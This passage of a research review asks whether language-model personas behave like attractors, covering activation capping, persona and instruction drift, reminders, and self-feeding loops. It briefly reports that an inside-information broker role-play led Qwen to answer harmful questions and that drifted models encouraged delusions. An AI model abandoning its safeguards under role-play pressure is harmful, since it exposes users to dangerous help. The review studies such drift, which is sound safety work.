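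The models scored about the same with the cap as without it on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the settings partly by their results on these same prompts and tests, so performance on new material might be somewhat worse. They also replayed the user messages from the case studies with the chosen settings. Qwen's replies no longer encouraged the delusion, and Llama's acknowledged the signs of serious distress.

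Capping probably adjusts activations in a good deal of text where nothing has drifted. According to Lu and colleagues, the threshold is close to the default assistant's average projection, and many ordinary activations must be below that average. Anthropic, however, describes capping as a light touch that acts only when activations leave the normal range.

### A valley or a flat table

Post-training clearly gives a model a regular starting point. The question is whether the model also tends to return there when pushed away, like the ball in the valley from the first section. A ball on a flat table does not come back when pushed, even if it always starts from the same spot.

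The drift experiment cannot show whether the default persona is an attractor, because the user keeps disclosing or probing until the conversation ends. A low projection at turn 15 could mean that this constant pressure is holding the model away from the default persona against a pull back toward it, or that no such pull exists.

Lu and colleagues see "the presence of an Assistant attractor" in one conversation. The conversation began with an instruction to play a broker of inside information, and Qwen's projection dropped. The projection fell further when the user asked about the broker's background, then rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, eventually returning to the assistant's range. Qwen had answered all the earlier harmful questions, but it refused the next one in half of the repeated runs.

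The projection returned towards its default here, but not simply because the pressure away from it had stopped. The user had started pushing the other way, since requests for explanations are among the messages that keep a model near its default in any conversation. Requests for edits also favour the assistant, which likewise explains some writing conversations in which the projection began low and then rose. The broker conversation also shows that a normal projection need not mean normal behaviour. Qwen still failed to refuse in half the runs, although in the main test none of the three models gave harmful answers to more than 4.5% of questions when they had no character to play. The instruction to be a broker was still in the context, and it evidently still affected Qwen's behaviour in some way that the axis does not capture.

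The need for a cap also suggests that any pull back is weak. In the one-well system, a constant push u moves the resting point to u/(1 − k), where k is the share of the displacement that survives each step. A push of 1 holds the state at 5 when k = 0.8, but at only 1.25 when the pull is much stronger (k = 0.2). A strong pull toward the assistant would likewise have kept the projection close to normal while the user talked about loneliness, and a cap would have had little effect. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the default persona.

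This argument is limited because nobody has an independent measure of how hard an emotional conversation pushes the model away from the default persona. A large displacement could come from a weak pull back or a very strong push, and any attractor with a finite pull allows some displacement.

Lu and colleagues had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get useful effects, which also suggests that later layers don't pull activations toward the assistant. If they did, raising the projection at one layer should have produced much of the effect. Later layers may instead have retrieved information from the conversation through attention and restored the drifted character, as seems to have happened when Shih and colleagues replaced a single activation. But a correction at one layer may also have been too small.

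### Paraphrases that cluster

Some developers give an AI agent a long identity document that sets out its character, priorities and memory. In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) took one such document of 609 words, wrote seven paraphrases of it, and compared them with seven documents of similar format for other agents, such as a fitness coach and a legal adviser. Vasilenko ran each document through Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the activations over all its tokens at layers 8, 16 and 24.

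The original and its paraphrases lay closer to each other than to the other agents' documents at every layer. At layer 24, the average cosine distance was 0.0070 within the group and 0.0221 between the groups. Results were similar in Gemma 2 9B, and the gap remained when Vasilenko gave control documents the same headings and commands as the original.

This clustering, like that of tokens in the earlier theorems, does not show whether a disturbed run would return over time. Similar inputs can stay close together even when nothing pulls them together. For example, doubling turns 1.00 and 1.01 into 2.00 and 2.02, and turns 5 into 10. The first two numbers are still close to each other and far from the third, although every distance has doubled. Vasilenko claims only a geometric resemblance to an attractor.

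Distances shrink with depth both within the group and between different agents, so the shrinkage does not by itself show convergence across layers. As a share of the distance between groups, the distance within the group falls in Llama from 41% at layer 8 to 32% at layer 24, but rises slightly in Gemma, from 33% to 36%.

Several of Vasilenko's own controls favour a plainer explanation, that texts with similar content produce similar average activations:

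- Paraphrases of a document for a financial analyst also clustered.
- The effect disappeared when Vasilenko used only the last token's activation, from which the model predicts the next word.
- A scientific paper about the agent brought Llama's average activation 65% of the way from a neutral prompt to the identity document at layer 24. By the same measure, an unrelated paper on protein folding covered 55%.

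A small steering test offers some behavioural evidence. Vasilenko took the direction from the other agents' average to the group's average and added it at layer 24 while Llama answered five questions, such as what it remembered from past conversations. Keyword rules scored each answer from 0 to 5. The mean score was 1.40 without steering, 1.80 at strength 5, 1.40 at strength 10, 0.80 at strength 15 and 0.40 at strength 20. With the full document in the prompt, the mean was 2.00.

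The gain at low strength was two points out of a possible 25, both for mentions of memory. Vasilenko suggests that stronger steering overshoots the target region. But the answers were incoherent at strength 20, so this looks like the ordinary damage from steering too strongly. The test also kept the vector on throughout, so it could not show whether the agent's identity would have persisted without it.

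### What a return would look like

A default persona is an attractor only if the model returns to it from nearby states after the push away has ended, without being pushed back. One could test this with pairs of conversations. In one conversation, the user draws the model away from the assistant persona for ten turns, while in the other the user keeps to neutral subjects. Both users then send the same messages, and the experimenter tracks the gap between the two projections. If the gap is 10 when the identical messages begin, three simple accounts predict the following.

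| Account | Gap after one turn | Gap after three turns |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest message matters | 0 | 0 |
| The model relaxes by a fifth per turn | 8 | 5.1 |
| The earlier text, or a second basin, holds the persona | 10 | 10 |

A gap that closes at once would also fit an extremely strong pull, but there would be no reason to assume one. A gradual return would be better evidence of a pull, provided that it does not depend on what the user sends. If the gap closes only after requests for instructions and stays open during small talk, the user's messages are causing it to close.

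The model should also return to the default persona from different characters, such as a mystic, a gloomy companion and a villain, and after steering has made it more assistant-like than usual. Finally, the measurement has to cover more than the axis, because the whole persona space accounts for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat, and in the broker conversation the projection was normal while the answers were abnormal.

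### An agent that lost its instructions

The nearest thing to such a release began as a software fault. A personal agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, one day referred to Paul as somebody else and denied that it could message its user. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced this to the agent software, which put the description of Paul into the system prompt at the start of a session but left it out on every later turn. The model was then no longer instructed to be Paul, though the conversation so far, including Paul's own messages, stayed in the context.

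Fraile Navarro recreated the fault under controlled conditions. After a single automated status check without the description, all 10 sessions showed some failure, and in 8 of them the model spoke of Paul as a third party. More checks, up to 15, did not make failure more likely. None of the 20 sessions with the description present on every turn showed a failure. The model could also revert without any outward sign. Some agents went back to chatting normally after the user corrected them, but when asked who was speaking, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 that still had the description. Most of the others said they were Claude.

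The model returns to its default character within a turn or two after an instruction ends. Fraile Navarro connects this with the attractor that Lu and colleagues describe. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) also reports behavioural evidence that assigned personas move toward a model's default over 100 turns.

However, the agent software's own system prompt, more than 27,000 characters long, stayed in place after Paul's description was gone, and it may have cued the identity to which the model returned. The speed of the change also fits a model that simply follows its current instructions. When the user had a conversation rich in Paul's character before the description disappeared, the model did not treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions. A pull toward the default should have affected those sessions too, unless the conversation was strong enough to counteract it.

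Earlier text can keep affecting a model's output despite a deliberate attempt to reverse its effect. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), simulated pressure made models favour a wrong answer to a factual question. Even after a later message told them to ignore the pressure and answer factually, the wrong answer often remained much more probable than in a conversation without the pressure. The same may hold for a character that a model has built up over many replies, although this result concerns only factual answers.

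Fraile Navarro's experiment could become a proper test if it removed the software's system prompt along with Paul's description, so that nothing in the context names Claude. It would also need to vary how much of Paul the earlier conversation contains and, after each of the next several turns, ask the model who is speaking. If the model returned to Claude even when the conversation contained a lot of Paul, and took longer to return the more it contained, the case for an attractor would be much stronger.

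## Does persona drift keep growing, level off or reverse?

Fraile Navarro's agent lost its character because the software dropped its instructions. Models can also lose a character while the instructions are still in the context, which researchers call persona drift or instruction drift. They use the same terms when a model with no assigned character moves away from its default persona. If the default persona were the only attractor, a model should drift from an assigned character to the default and stay there, and a model that had left the default should return once the cause was gone. Most behavioural studies cover only one of these kinds of drift, so their results may not apply to the other.

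### Eight rounds between two chatbots

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy might be told to reply in French and the other to respond with lots of joy. To test the first copy in round five, they went back to that point and replaced the partner's message with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A program then estimated how likely the answer was to be in French. The test questions never entered the actual conversation, so they could not remind the model of its instruction.

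In 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its system prompt less and less, and GPT-3.5 drifted too. Llama also began to follow its conversation partner's instruction. It had never seen that instruction, so it must have picked up the behaviour from the partner's messages. A pull toward the default persona does not explain this shift toward the partner.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, the prompt's share would fall smoothly with each new token. In one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B, however, the share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies, after the partner's message. If other heads behave the same way, a user's messages weaken an instruction more than the model's own text does, and a single long answer may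 weaken it very little.

The researchers only hypothesize that falling attention to the system prompt causes drift, because the two may occur together without one causing the other. To test whether more attention would help, they raised the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and scaled down the other shares so that the total stayed the same. With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The change kept Llama 2 70B to its instruction about as well as repeating the system prompt did, when both methods lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by a similar amount. It worked better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later. Extra attention therefore improves adherence, but it might do so even if something else caused the drift.

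### Earlier replies as examples

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, extended such tests to 50 turns and again found that compliance can fall with length. They gave four Gemma and Llama models conversations with prewritten replies that either all followed or all broke an instruction such as "Respond in bullet points". The models were much more likely to follow the instruction when the earlier replies had followed it. The earlier replies affected compliance more than whether the instruction appeared only at the start or in every user message. The two smaller models continued the pattern even when the conversation had never contained the instruction.

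In another test, every prewritten reply followed the instruction except one, five turns before the end. Gemma 2 27B complied in 74% of cases in 10-turn conversations, 34% at 25 turns and 32% at 50. Nearly all of the drop came from instructions about style, where compliance fell from 84% to 2%. For instructions such as never using the word "hate", it fell only from 65% to 58%. A model that ignores such an instruction will often comply by accident, so tests that use them can make drift look much milder.

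The model's earlier disobedient replies explain only part of the drop in compliance. When Robinette and colleagues had a model rewrite each disobedient reply in the history so that it obeyed, compliance at 50 turns rose only to 40%. Repeating the instruction after each failure raised it to 76%. For Gemma 2 27B, distance from the instruction evidently matters a great deal, even when almost every reply in between follows it.

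In conversations between two models, some drift also comes from confusion about who wrote what. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) relabelled the conversation history given to each model, marking its own messages as "self" and the other model's as "partner". Over 20 messages, all three models tested then stayed closer to their original answers when asked about their persona's emotions and concerns. Human raters found a model taking on its partner's role in 9% to 82% of conversations with the ordinary format, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new labels. Such confusion may partly explain why Llama adopted its partner's instruction.

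These averages may hide sudden changes in single conversations. *From Drift to Snap*, an informal study of 50-turn dialogues in Llama 3.1 70B, describes instruction violation as a phase transition rather than gradual drift, but it used a small sample from one model.

### A model in which drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift does not keep accumulating. They compare the model under test with a reference model, GPT-4.1, that has the user's original goal and reads the same conversation. If q(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to the next token y, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

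D = Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)].

It is 0 when the models agree, and grows when the tested model favours tokens to which the reference gives little probability. From one turn to the next, D changes according to

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − reminder.

The function g describes any systematic growth or pull, and the last term is how much a reminder of the goal lowers the divergence.

Suppose g(D) = −0.3 (D − 1) and there is no noise. Starting from 0, D rises to 0.3, 0.51 and 0.66 and levels off at 1, where g is zero. This is like the one-well system from the first section, except that 70% of the distance to the resting point remains after each step instead of 80%. A reminder that lowers D by 0.15 every turn moves the resting point to 0.5, where it cancels the upward pull of −0.3 × (0.5 − 1) = 0.15. A single reminder only lowers D from 1 to 0.85, and about half of that reduction is gone two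 turns later.

Dongre and colleagues tested this in two settings. In the first, a model had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user made requests such as a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. Over eight turns, the average divergence settled near 15 for Llama 3.1 70B and 17.5 for the 8B model. In the second, models played shop or airline customers with a fixed goal. Their average divergence was between 5.8 and 6.9, and reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered it by 6% to 12%. A judge model's rating of how well the customer stuck to the profile and goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

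### A restoring force or a limited scale?

A flat curve is weak evidence of a pull. In the customer conversations, divergence stayed within a narrow band from the early turns on, so they don't show it returning from a higher level. A model that always differs from GPT-4.1 by about the same amount would produce the same curve. GPT-4.1, the reference, also receives the conversation so far, including the drifted messages. If these messages shift its predictions in the same direction, D stays low even though both models have moved away from the original goal.

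To look for a pull more directly, Dongre and colleagues fitted the change in D from one turn to the next as a + bD. They take a negative b as evidence of a restoring force, since it means that D tends to fall after a high value, but random variation around a fixed level also makes b negative. If D were a fresh random draw around 15 at every turn, a value of 18 would on average be followed by 15. The slope b would then be −1, and the line would explain half of the variance in the changes. Without reminders, the fits for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B have slopes of −0.96 and −1.05, and each explains 49% of the variance, which is what one would expect from noise around a fixed level.

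Other fits do not match the equilibrium account either. With reminders, the slope for the 8B model is −2.44, so a deviation of 1 above the resting point would become 1.44 below it, then 2.07 above, and the swings would keep growing. For the 70B model, reminders raised the estimated resting point from 14.8 to 15.7. None of these estimates can be very precise, because eight turns provide only seven changes between turns.

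Drift can also level off because the scale used to measure it is limited. A compliance rate cannot fall below zero, so it stops changing once a model has lost its persona completely. Kullback–Leibler divergence has no fixed maximum, but two fluent models answering the same message will usually agree on most of the grammar and much of the content, which limits how far they diverge. Distinguishing a pull from a limited scale requires displacing the model and seeing whether it goes back.

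### Reminders that wear off

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) used reminders to counter drift. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with symptoms of ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, and the student spoke in half of them. After every four turns, four judge models rated the latest messages on 18 symptoms, which gave a total score between 0 and 54.

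Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the seventh. It fell fastest at the beginning, then by about 2.4 points per rating, and was still falling at the end. Leins and colleagues point out that this need not contradict the equilibrium account, because customers in a shop keep hearing requests related to their goal, whereas the friend never mentioned the student's assigned symptoms.

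A gradual approach to a fixed level would fit these figures. If the score lost 35% of its distance from a level of 6 between ratings, it would go from 27.5 to about 20, 15, 12, 10, 8.5 and 7.6. That matches the first score, the last score and the average later decline. But the starting point, the level and the rate are three adjustable numbers fitted to three summary figures, so the match shows only that a pull toward a fixed level is possible. The score would have to level off even without such a pull, because a continued decline of 2.4 points per rating would take it from 7.6 to zero in just over three more ratings. Part of the decline may also have nothing to do with persona, if the student mentions the most striking symptoms first and then moves on to other things.

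The scores after reminders are more informative. The researchers inserted each reminder for a single reply and then removed it from the context, leaving only the student's reply. With three evenly spaced reminders, the score hardly changed on average from one rating to the next if a reminder came in between (−0.6 points for a short reminder and +0.8 for the full persona description), but fell by about 5 points if none did. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the intervals without a reminder include the steep initial decline. Still, the average scores oscillated as one would expect if each reminder pushed the model toward the persona and the effect then wore off, so one reply in character was not enough to keep the next few in character.

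The content of the reminder mattered more than its timing:

| Reminder | Reduction in the later rate of decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
| Two sentences that refer back to the persona | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| The full persona description | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| New instructions about the symptoms that had changed | 87% | 18.9 |

The ranges cover two schedules. One gave three fixed reminders, and the other gave a reminder whenever the score had moved too far from its first value. The second schedule usually gave more reminders but was no better overall. Another model wrote the instructions in the last row after seeing the ratings for each symptom. Those ratings were also used to measure success, so the instructions may have taught the student to display the items on the questionnaire more than to stay in character.

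### Leaving the default during coding

*ContextEcho* measures the opposite movement, away from typical assistant behavior, in real coding sessions where nobody has assigned a persona. It copies the conversation at some point, asks an unrelated question in the copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and then discards the copy. A judge model scores the answer from 0 to 3, where 3 means it disclaims preferences like a typical assistant and 0 means it does something like declare a love of Python. Drift is the average score after filler of the same length minus the average score after the real session.

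On one session of 9,643 agent steps (single actions, such as editing a file), 17 of 23 models from ten organisations drifted by at least 0.3 points. However, Claude wrote the replies in this session, so the result for other companies' models shows how far they adopt Claude's manner rather than how they would drift in a session of their own.

A closer look at the first 1,500 steps of the session found that onset differed even between models from the same company:

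| Model | Drift at step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Most of these values are uncertain by about 0.4 points either way, so the small ups and downs mean little. In the three models that drifted, most of the change came within 25 steps. Across 57 sessions, drift in Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly smaller in the last third than in the first. In most of these measurements, the model read only a fixed-length part of the session, which would help keep the curve flat. A rerun with the full text also found no overall change, but it could not rule out a change of almost 0.2 points in either direction.

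When a session becomes too long for the context window, the coding software replaces older text with a summary. This compaction barely affected drift, which changed by an average of −0.03 points over 169 compactions. Shuffled text from the same session, or text from an unrelated one, caused about as much drift as the real history, so drift seems to depend more on the kind of text in the context than on what has happened in the session. That would explain why compaction has little effect, since a summary of coding work is still text about coding work.

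The size of the drift is much less certain than these comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5's average drift ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 across five judge models, so even the direction depended on the judge. The judges' rankings of models by drift were more consistent. Among the newest models tested, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

A reminder of about 78 tokens brought the answers close to the maximum score in nearly all models, and its effect showed no decline over 100 further messages in Claude Sonnet 5. The reminder stayed in the context, unlike those in the ADHD conversations. The effect of restating the session's original goal in the same way faded. For Claude Sonnet 5, putting the reminder's instructions at the start of the context and again just before the question worked as well as the reminder (2.99 and 2.91 points, compared with 1.54 without either).

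But these scores do not show that the drift reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.47 after filler, 0.83 after the real session and 3.00 with the reminder, far above its score after filler. The reminder states that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which nearly determines its answer to a question about beautiful code. This is a new influence on the answer, and it would probably work just as well on a model that had not drifted.

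*ContextEcho* also tried to undo drift in Qwen 3 32B by steering the model back along Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis. The projection recovered, but the answers became slightly less assistant-like. The test did not check whether steering had damaged the text, which could also explain this decline. Even so, the result matches the broker conversation, where the projection returned to normal but Qwen's behaviour did not fully recover.

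### Where one attractor fits and where it fails

The ADHD conversations come closest to the pattern expected from a single attractor. The persona fades quickly at first, then more slowly, and fades again after each reminder. Earlier work with the same method found little drift in students with mild or no symptoms, which fits if they started near the attractor. But scores that start low have little room to fall, so this last result would appear even without an attractor.

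The coding sessions fit a one-well system less well. Such a system would settle at a displaced level under a constant push, and coding text could supply that push for thousands of steps. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had moved almost its full distance after one step, which suggests that it responds to the text in front of it and has no slow return of its own. The neutral-message test from the last section could settle this. *ContextEcho* came close to such a test with short exchanges about unrelated tasks, such as converting kilometres to metres. These exchanges raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by 0.35 to 0.62 points, which is more than its average drift of about 0.17, so they were pushing the model too.

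The results on earlier replies are the hardest to reconcile with a single attractor, which should make runs from different starting points converge. After up to 50 turns under the same instruction, models given prewritten obedient replies still behaved very differently from models given disobedient ones, and Robinette and colleagues found that the pattern of replies mattered more in longer conversations. But the prewritten replies continued to influence the models throughout, so these results do not show whether the models would converge on their own. If the models wrote the next 20 replies themselves and still did not converge, that would rule out a single attractor for that instruction.

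The attractor explanation could still hold if the attractor's position depends on the conversation, so that a coding session settles at one point and a chat about school at another. But this version would fit almost any flat curve unless it also predicts where a new run will settle. The ADHD set-up could test such a prediction. If a student with severe symptoms ends near a score of 6, an exceptionally calm and organised student who starts near 0 should rise toward 6 when talking to the same friend. Fading instructions alone could also produce this result, because both students would lose their personas and become the same default character. A student who stayed near 0 would count against both explanations.

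## Do models that read their own output settle into attractors?

In the conversations of the last two sections, new text from a user or a fixed task kept influencing the model. A model that reads its own output largely avoids this influence, because its instruction stays the same at every step and only the text it has just written changes. Researchers have built such loops in several ways, which differ mainly in how much earlier text stays in the model's context.

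### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. If P is one round of paraphrasing and T(n) is the text after n rounds, then

T(n+1) = P(T(n)).

In each round the model sees only the latest version and builds its cache from scratch, so the text is the whole state.

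One might expect the wording to wander further and further from the original. Instead, it soon alternated between two groups of similar versions. GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in rounds 7 and 9, but in round 8 that it "acts as a protection". To measure this, Wang and colleagues computed d, the share of the text one has to edit to turn one version into another, for versions two rounds apart. Their periodicity score is

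τ = 1 − average of d(T(n), T(n−2)),

which is 1 if every version exactly repeats the one before last. On English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

A high τ does not establish a cycle by itself, because a text that has stopped changing, or changes very slowly, also scores high. In a cycle, neighbouring versions also differ more than versions two rounds apart. Slow change may explain why two results on translation appear to conflict. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that distortion accumulates when models translate a text repeatedly, whereas Wang and colleagues measured a τ of 0.87 for back-and-forth translation. A loop that changes 3% of its text every two rounds would score 0.97 and could still end up far from the original.

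The two-step cycle probably results from the task. A paraphrase has to differ from its source, so the text cannot settle on a single version, and the shortest possible cycle has two steps. Paraphrasing is also reversible, since the previous version is always a valid paraphrase of the current one. Over successive rounds, each new version became more predictable to the models from the last, and the previous version became almost as predictable from the new one. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and asked for a wording that differed from both, the loop settled into a cycle of three.

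The narrowing to a few wordings comes from the model, but the selection method strengthened it. In each round, the most probable of ten sampled candidates was kept, which makes P nearly deterministic. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle. Picking the least predictable one also weakened it, but lost some of the meaning.

To test how robust the cycle was, they edited 5% of the text after every round. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms, to 0.66 with random insertions and deletions, and to 0.62 when they swapped words. Alternating between four prompts or four models did not break the cycle either. The result with alternating models suggests that different models prefer some of the same wordings.

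A loop near an attractor should survive constant small disturbances, but a loop that kept each new synonym and went on alternating would also score well. A cleaner test would rewrite the sentence once, in round 8, and then leave the loop alone. If the old pair of wordings came back, the cycle would be a true attractor. If the loop settled on a new pair, there would be many neighboring cycles, each with a small basin or none at all.

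### When the partner is another model

The best-known loop of this kind is a conversation between two copies of Claude. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, which described a "spiritual bliss" attractor. In about 90% or more of these conversations, the two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to messages made up mostly of symbols.

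One proposed explanation is that each copy replies slightly more warmly than the other did. If every reply added 10%, twenty replies would multiply the warmth by 6.7. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* raises the same possibility for texts that pass from model to model, where biases too small to notice in one output may grow along the chain. Amplification explains why a conversation leaves its starting point, just as any small disturbance grows at the midpoint of the two-well system. It does not explain why so many conversations end in the same place, which also requires something to stop the growth.

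Ko and Geiping looked for such end points in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, using seven models. The opposing sides were taken by two copies of the same model in self-play and by two different models in mixed play. Ko and Geiping used a separate embedding model to turn each reply into a vector of 384 numbers that captures its meaning, then subtracted the average vector for the topic. These vectors describe the text, whereas the persona space of Lu and colleagues describes activations.

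The self-play debates started close together and moved apart over the turns, until each model's replies occupied a separate region. Selected debates ended in similar regions when Ko and Geiping repeated them with three random seeds, and the pattern also appeared when both copies had the neutral role of discussant. They measured the separation by dividing the mean squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own replies. All scores were above 1, ranging from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, which Ko and Geiping take as evidence that the regions are separate.

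However, the score cannot fall below 1. If W_A and W_B are the spreads of the two sets and D is the distance between their averages, the mean squared distance between the sets is W_A + W_B + D², so

S = 1 + (W_B + D²) / W_A.

Two sets that overlap completely and have equal spreads score 2, and four of the eight reported scores are below that, so the repeated runs and the growing separation are better evidence than the score. But separate regions can form without a pull toward them. A model with a distinctive style would land in its own region even if it ignored most of the conversation.

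In mixed play, the two models' final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than their self-play replies had been. The figure ranged from 68% for two small GPT models to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. To find out which model had moved, Ko and Geiping computed a partnerward pull. Let s_A and s_B be the end points of models A and B in self-play, and m_A the end point of A when it debates B. Then

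α = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|².

This measure is 0 if A ends where it would have ended with a copy of itself, and 1 if it moves all the way to B's end point. Averages ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. The models also moved sideways, off the line between the two self-play end points, by 73% to 89% of the distance between those points.

Chance alone can produce some of this pull, because the same end point s_A appears in both factors of the product. Suppose A's debates end at (0, 5) or (0, −5) at random, regardless of partner, and B's end at (10, 0). Then α is 0 when A's self-play and mixed debates end at the same point and 0.4 when they end at opposite points, so it averages 0.2 even though B has no influence. Computing α from two independent self-play runs of the same model would show how large this error is in practice.

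The comparison between partners is more reliable, because subtracting one model's pull from the other's cancels part of the error. By this measure, Claude Haiku moved every partner more than the partner moved it. There is also behavioural evidence, since Claude Haiku comments on the conversation itself far more than the other models do, and its partners did so more often when debating Claude Haiku than in self-play.

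If a model ends up partway toward its partner, it may be a system with one attractor under a constant push, or it may be imitating whatever style is in its context. One test would be to replace the partner with a second copy of the first model after turn 20. If the conversation then moved to that model's usual region while the partner's messages were still in the context, that would be much stronger evidence for an attractor.

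### Inserted text and a short memory

Changing the partner is a continuing disturbance. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski instead used a disturbance with a definite size and time. GPT-4o-mini continued a text for 30 steps, and the program appended each output to the context. Midway, Kaplanski inserted a passage from a late step of another run, so that it read like a plausible continuation. Kaplanski defined the end state as whichever of 12 clusters the last 4,000 characters of the context belonged to.

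Two undisturbed runs with the same prompt ended in different clusters 35% of the time because the model samples its words at random. Inserting about 40 tokens, or two sentences, into one of the runs raised this rate to 50%, an increase of about 15 percentage points. Inserting 400 tokens raised it by 32 points, the largest effect Kaplanski measured in this series. With unrelated encyclopaedia-style text, the rate stayed near the level of chance.

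The 35% means either that a prompt can lead at random to one of several end states, or that the clusters divide one broad region with no real borders inside it. The clustering method can't distinguish between these explanations because it always produces 12 groups.

A different final cluster also does not show that the insertion had a lasting effect. Kaplanski therefore counted a lasting escape only if the run changed cluster right after the insertion and was still outside its original cluster at the end. The result depended on the loop's memory:

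| Inserted tokens | Context limited to the last 12,000 characters | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 36% escaped | About 50% escaped |
| 1,500 | – | 75–80% escaped |

With limited memory, the inserted passage dropped out of the context after 10 to 15 steps. A run that is back in its original cluster at step 30 may have returned only because the program had deleted the passage that was keeping it away, so its return doesn't show that an attractor pulled it back.

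Forgetting does not explain every return, though. At 400 tokens, half of the runs failed to escape even though the whole passage stayed in context. The original text also stayed in context, and it may have outweighed the insertion even if there was no attractor.

A lasting escape with full history also doesn't show that the run has reached a second attractor, because the inserted passage stays in the context and continues to influence the output. It is, however, evidence against a slow return. When Kaplanski continued the runs with 1,500, 2,000 or 3,000 inserted tokens for another 50 steps, the share still in the cluster they had jumped to went from 51%, 32% and 41% to 53%, 46% and 46%, respectively. The content of the insertion mattered as well as its length. At these lengths, 74% to 79% of runs escaped after a mixture of passages, but only 54% to 58% did after one passage repeated many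 times.

A better test would delete only the inserted passage after a few steps. This would end the passage's direct influence but leave the text the model had written since, so one could see whether that text was enough to keep the run away from the attractor.

In a loop where each output replaces the previous text, as in the paraphrase experiments, an inserted passage becomes the entire next state, so nearly every run changes cluster immediately. When the model only read the passage for one step and the loop kept the model's own output, 12% to 32% of runs switched, so most of the apparent fragility came from the rule for updating the context.

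### Feeding back a mixture of tokens

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removed both the random choice of words and the growing context. Where ordinary generation feeds back the embedding of one chosen token, some newer inference methods, such as Soft Thinking, feed back a "soft token", the average of all token embeddings weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "it" a probability of 0.7 and "there" 0.3, the next input is 0.7 times the first embedding plus 0.3 times the second. Jones writes one step as

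F(x) = Eᵀ softmax(z(x)/T).

Here x is the vector the model reads after a fixed prompt, z(x) is the list of next-token scores, and T is the temperature. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and E holds one embedding per token, so multiplying by Eᵀ gives the average of the embeddings weighted by those probabilities. This average replaces x, and the model reads the same prompt again, followed by the new vector.

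In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model Jones studied most closely, the whole state is therefore 896 numbers. This state can return exactly to an earlier value, and the definitions of attractor and basin apply without the adjustments that a growing context requires. Steering adds αv after layer 12 at every position, including those in the prompt, with v scaled so that α is the length of the added vector as a fraction of a typical activation's length.

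Whether two nearby states approach each other or move apart depends on the derivative of F. In models that use the same embeddings for input and output, it has three factors:

DF(x) = (1/T) · Σ_p · J(x).

The network's Jacobian J(x) measures how much a small change in the input vector changes the final hidden state after passing through every layer. Σ_p is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's own probabilities p. It is large when several tokens with different embeddings have substantial probability, because a small change in the scores then moves the average embedding a long way. It is nearly zero when one token has almost all the probability. The factor 1/T, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the probabilities respond to a change in the scores.

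In a one-dimensional example, two tokens have embeddings 0 and 1, the temperature is 1, and the network multiplies small differences by 6. If the tokens are equally likely, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a small difference grows by a factor of 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 per step. If one token has a probability of 99%, the variance is about 0.01, and the difference shrinks to about 6% of its size per step.

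### Between repetition and chaos

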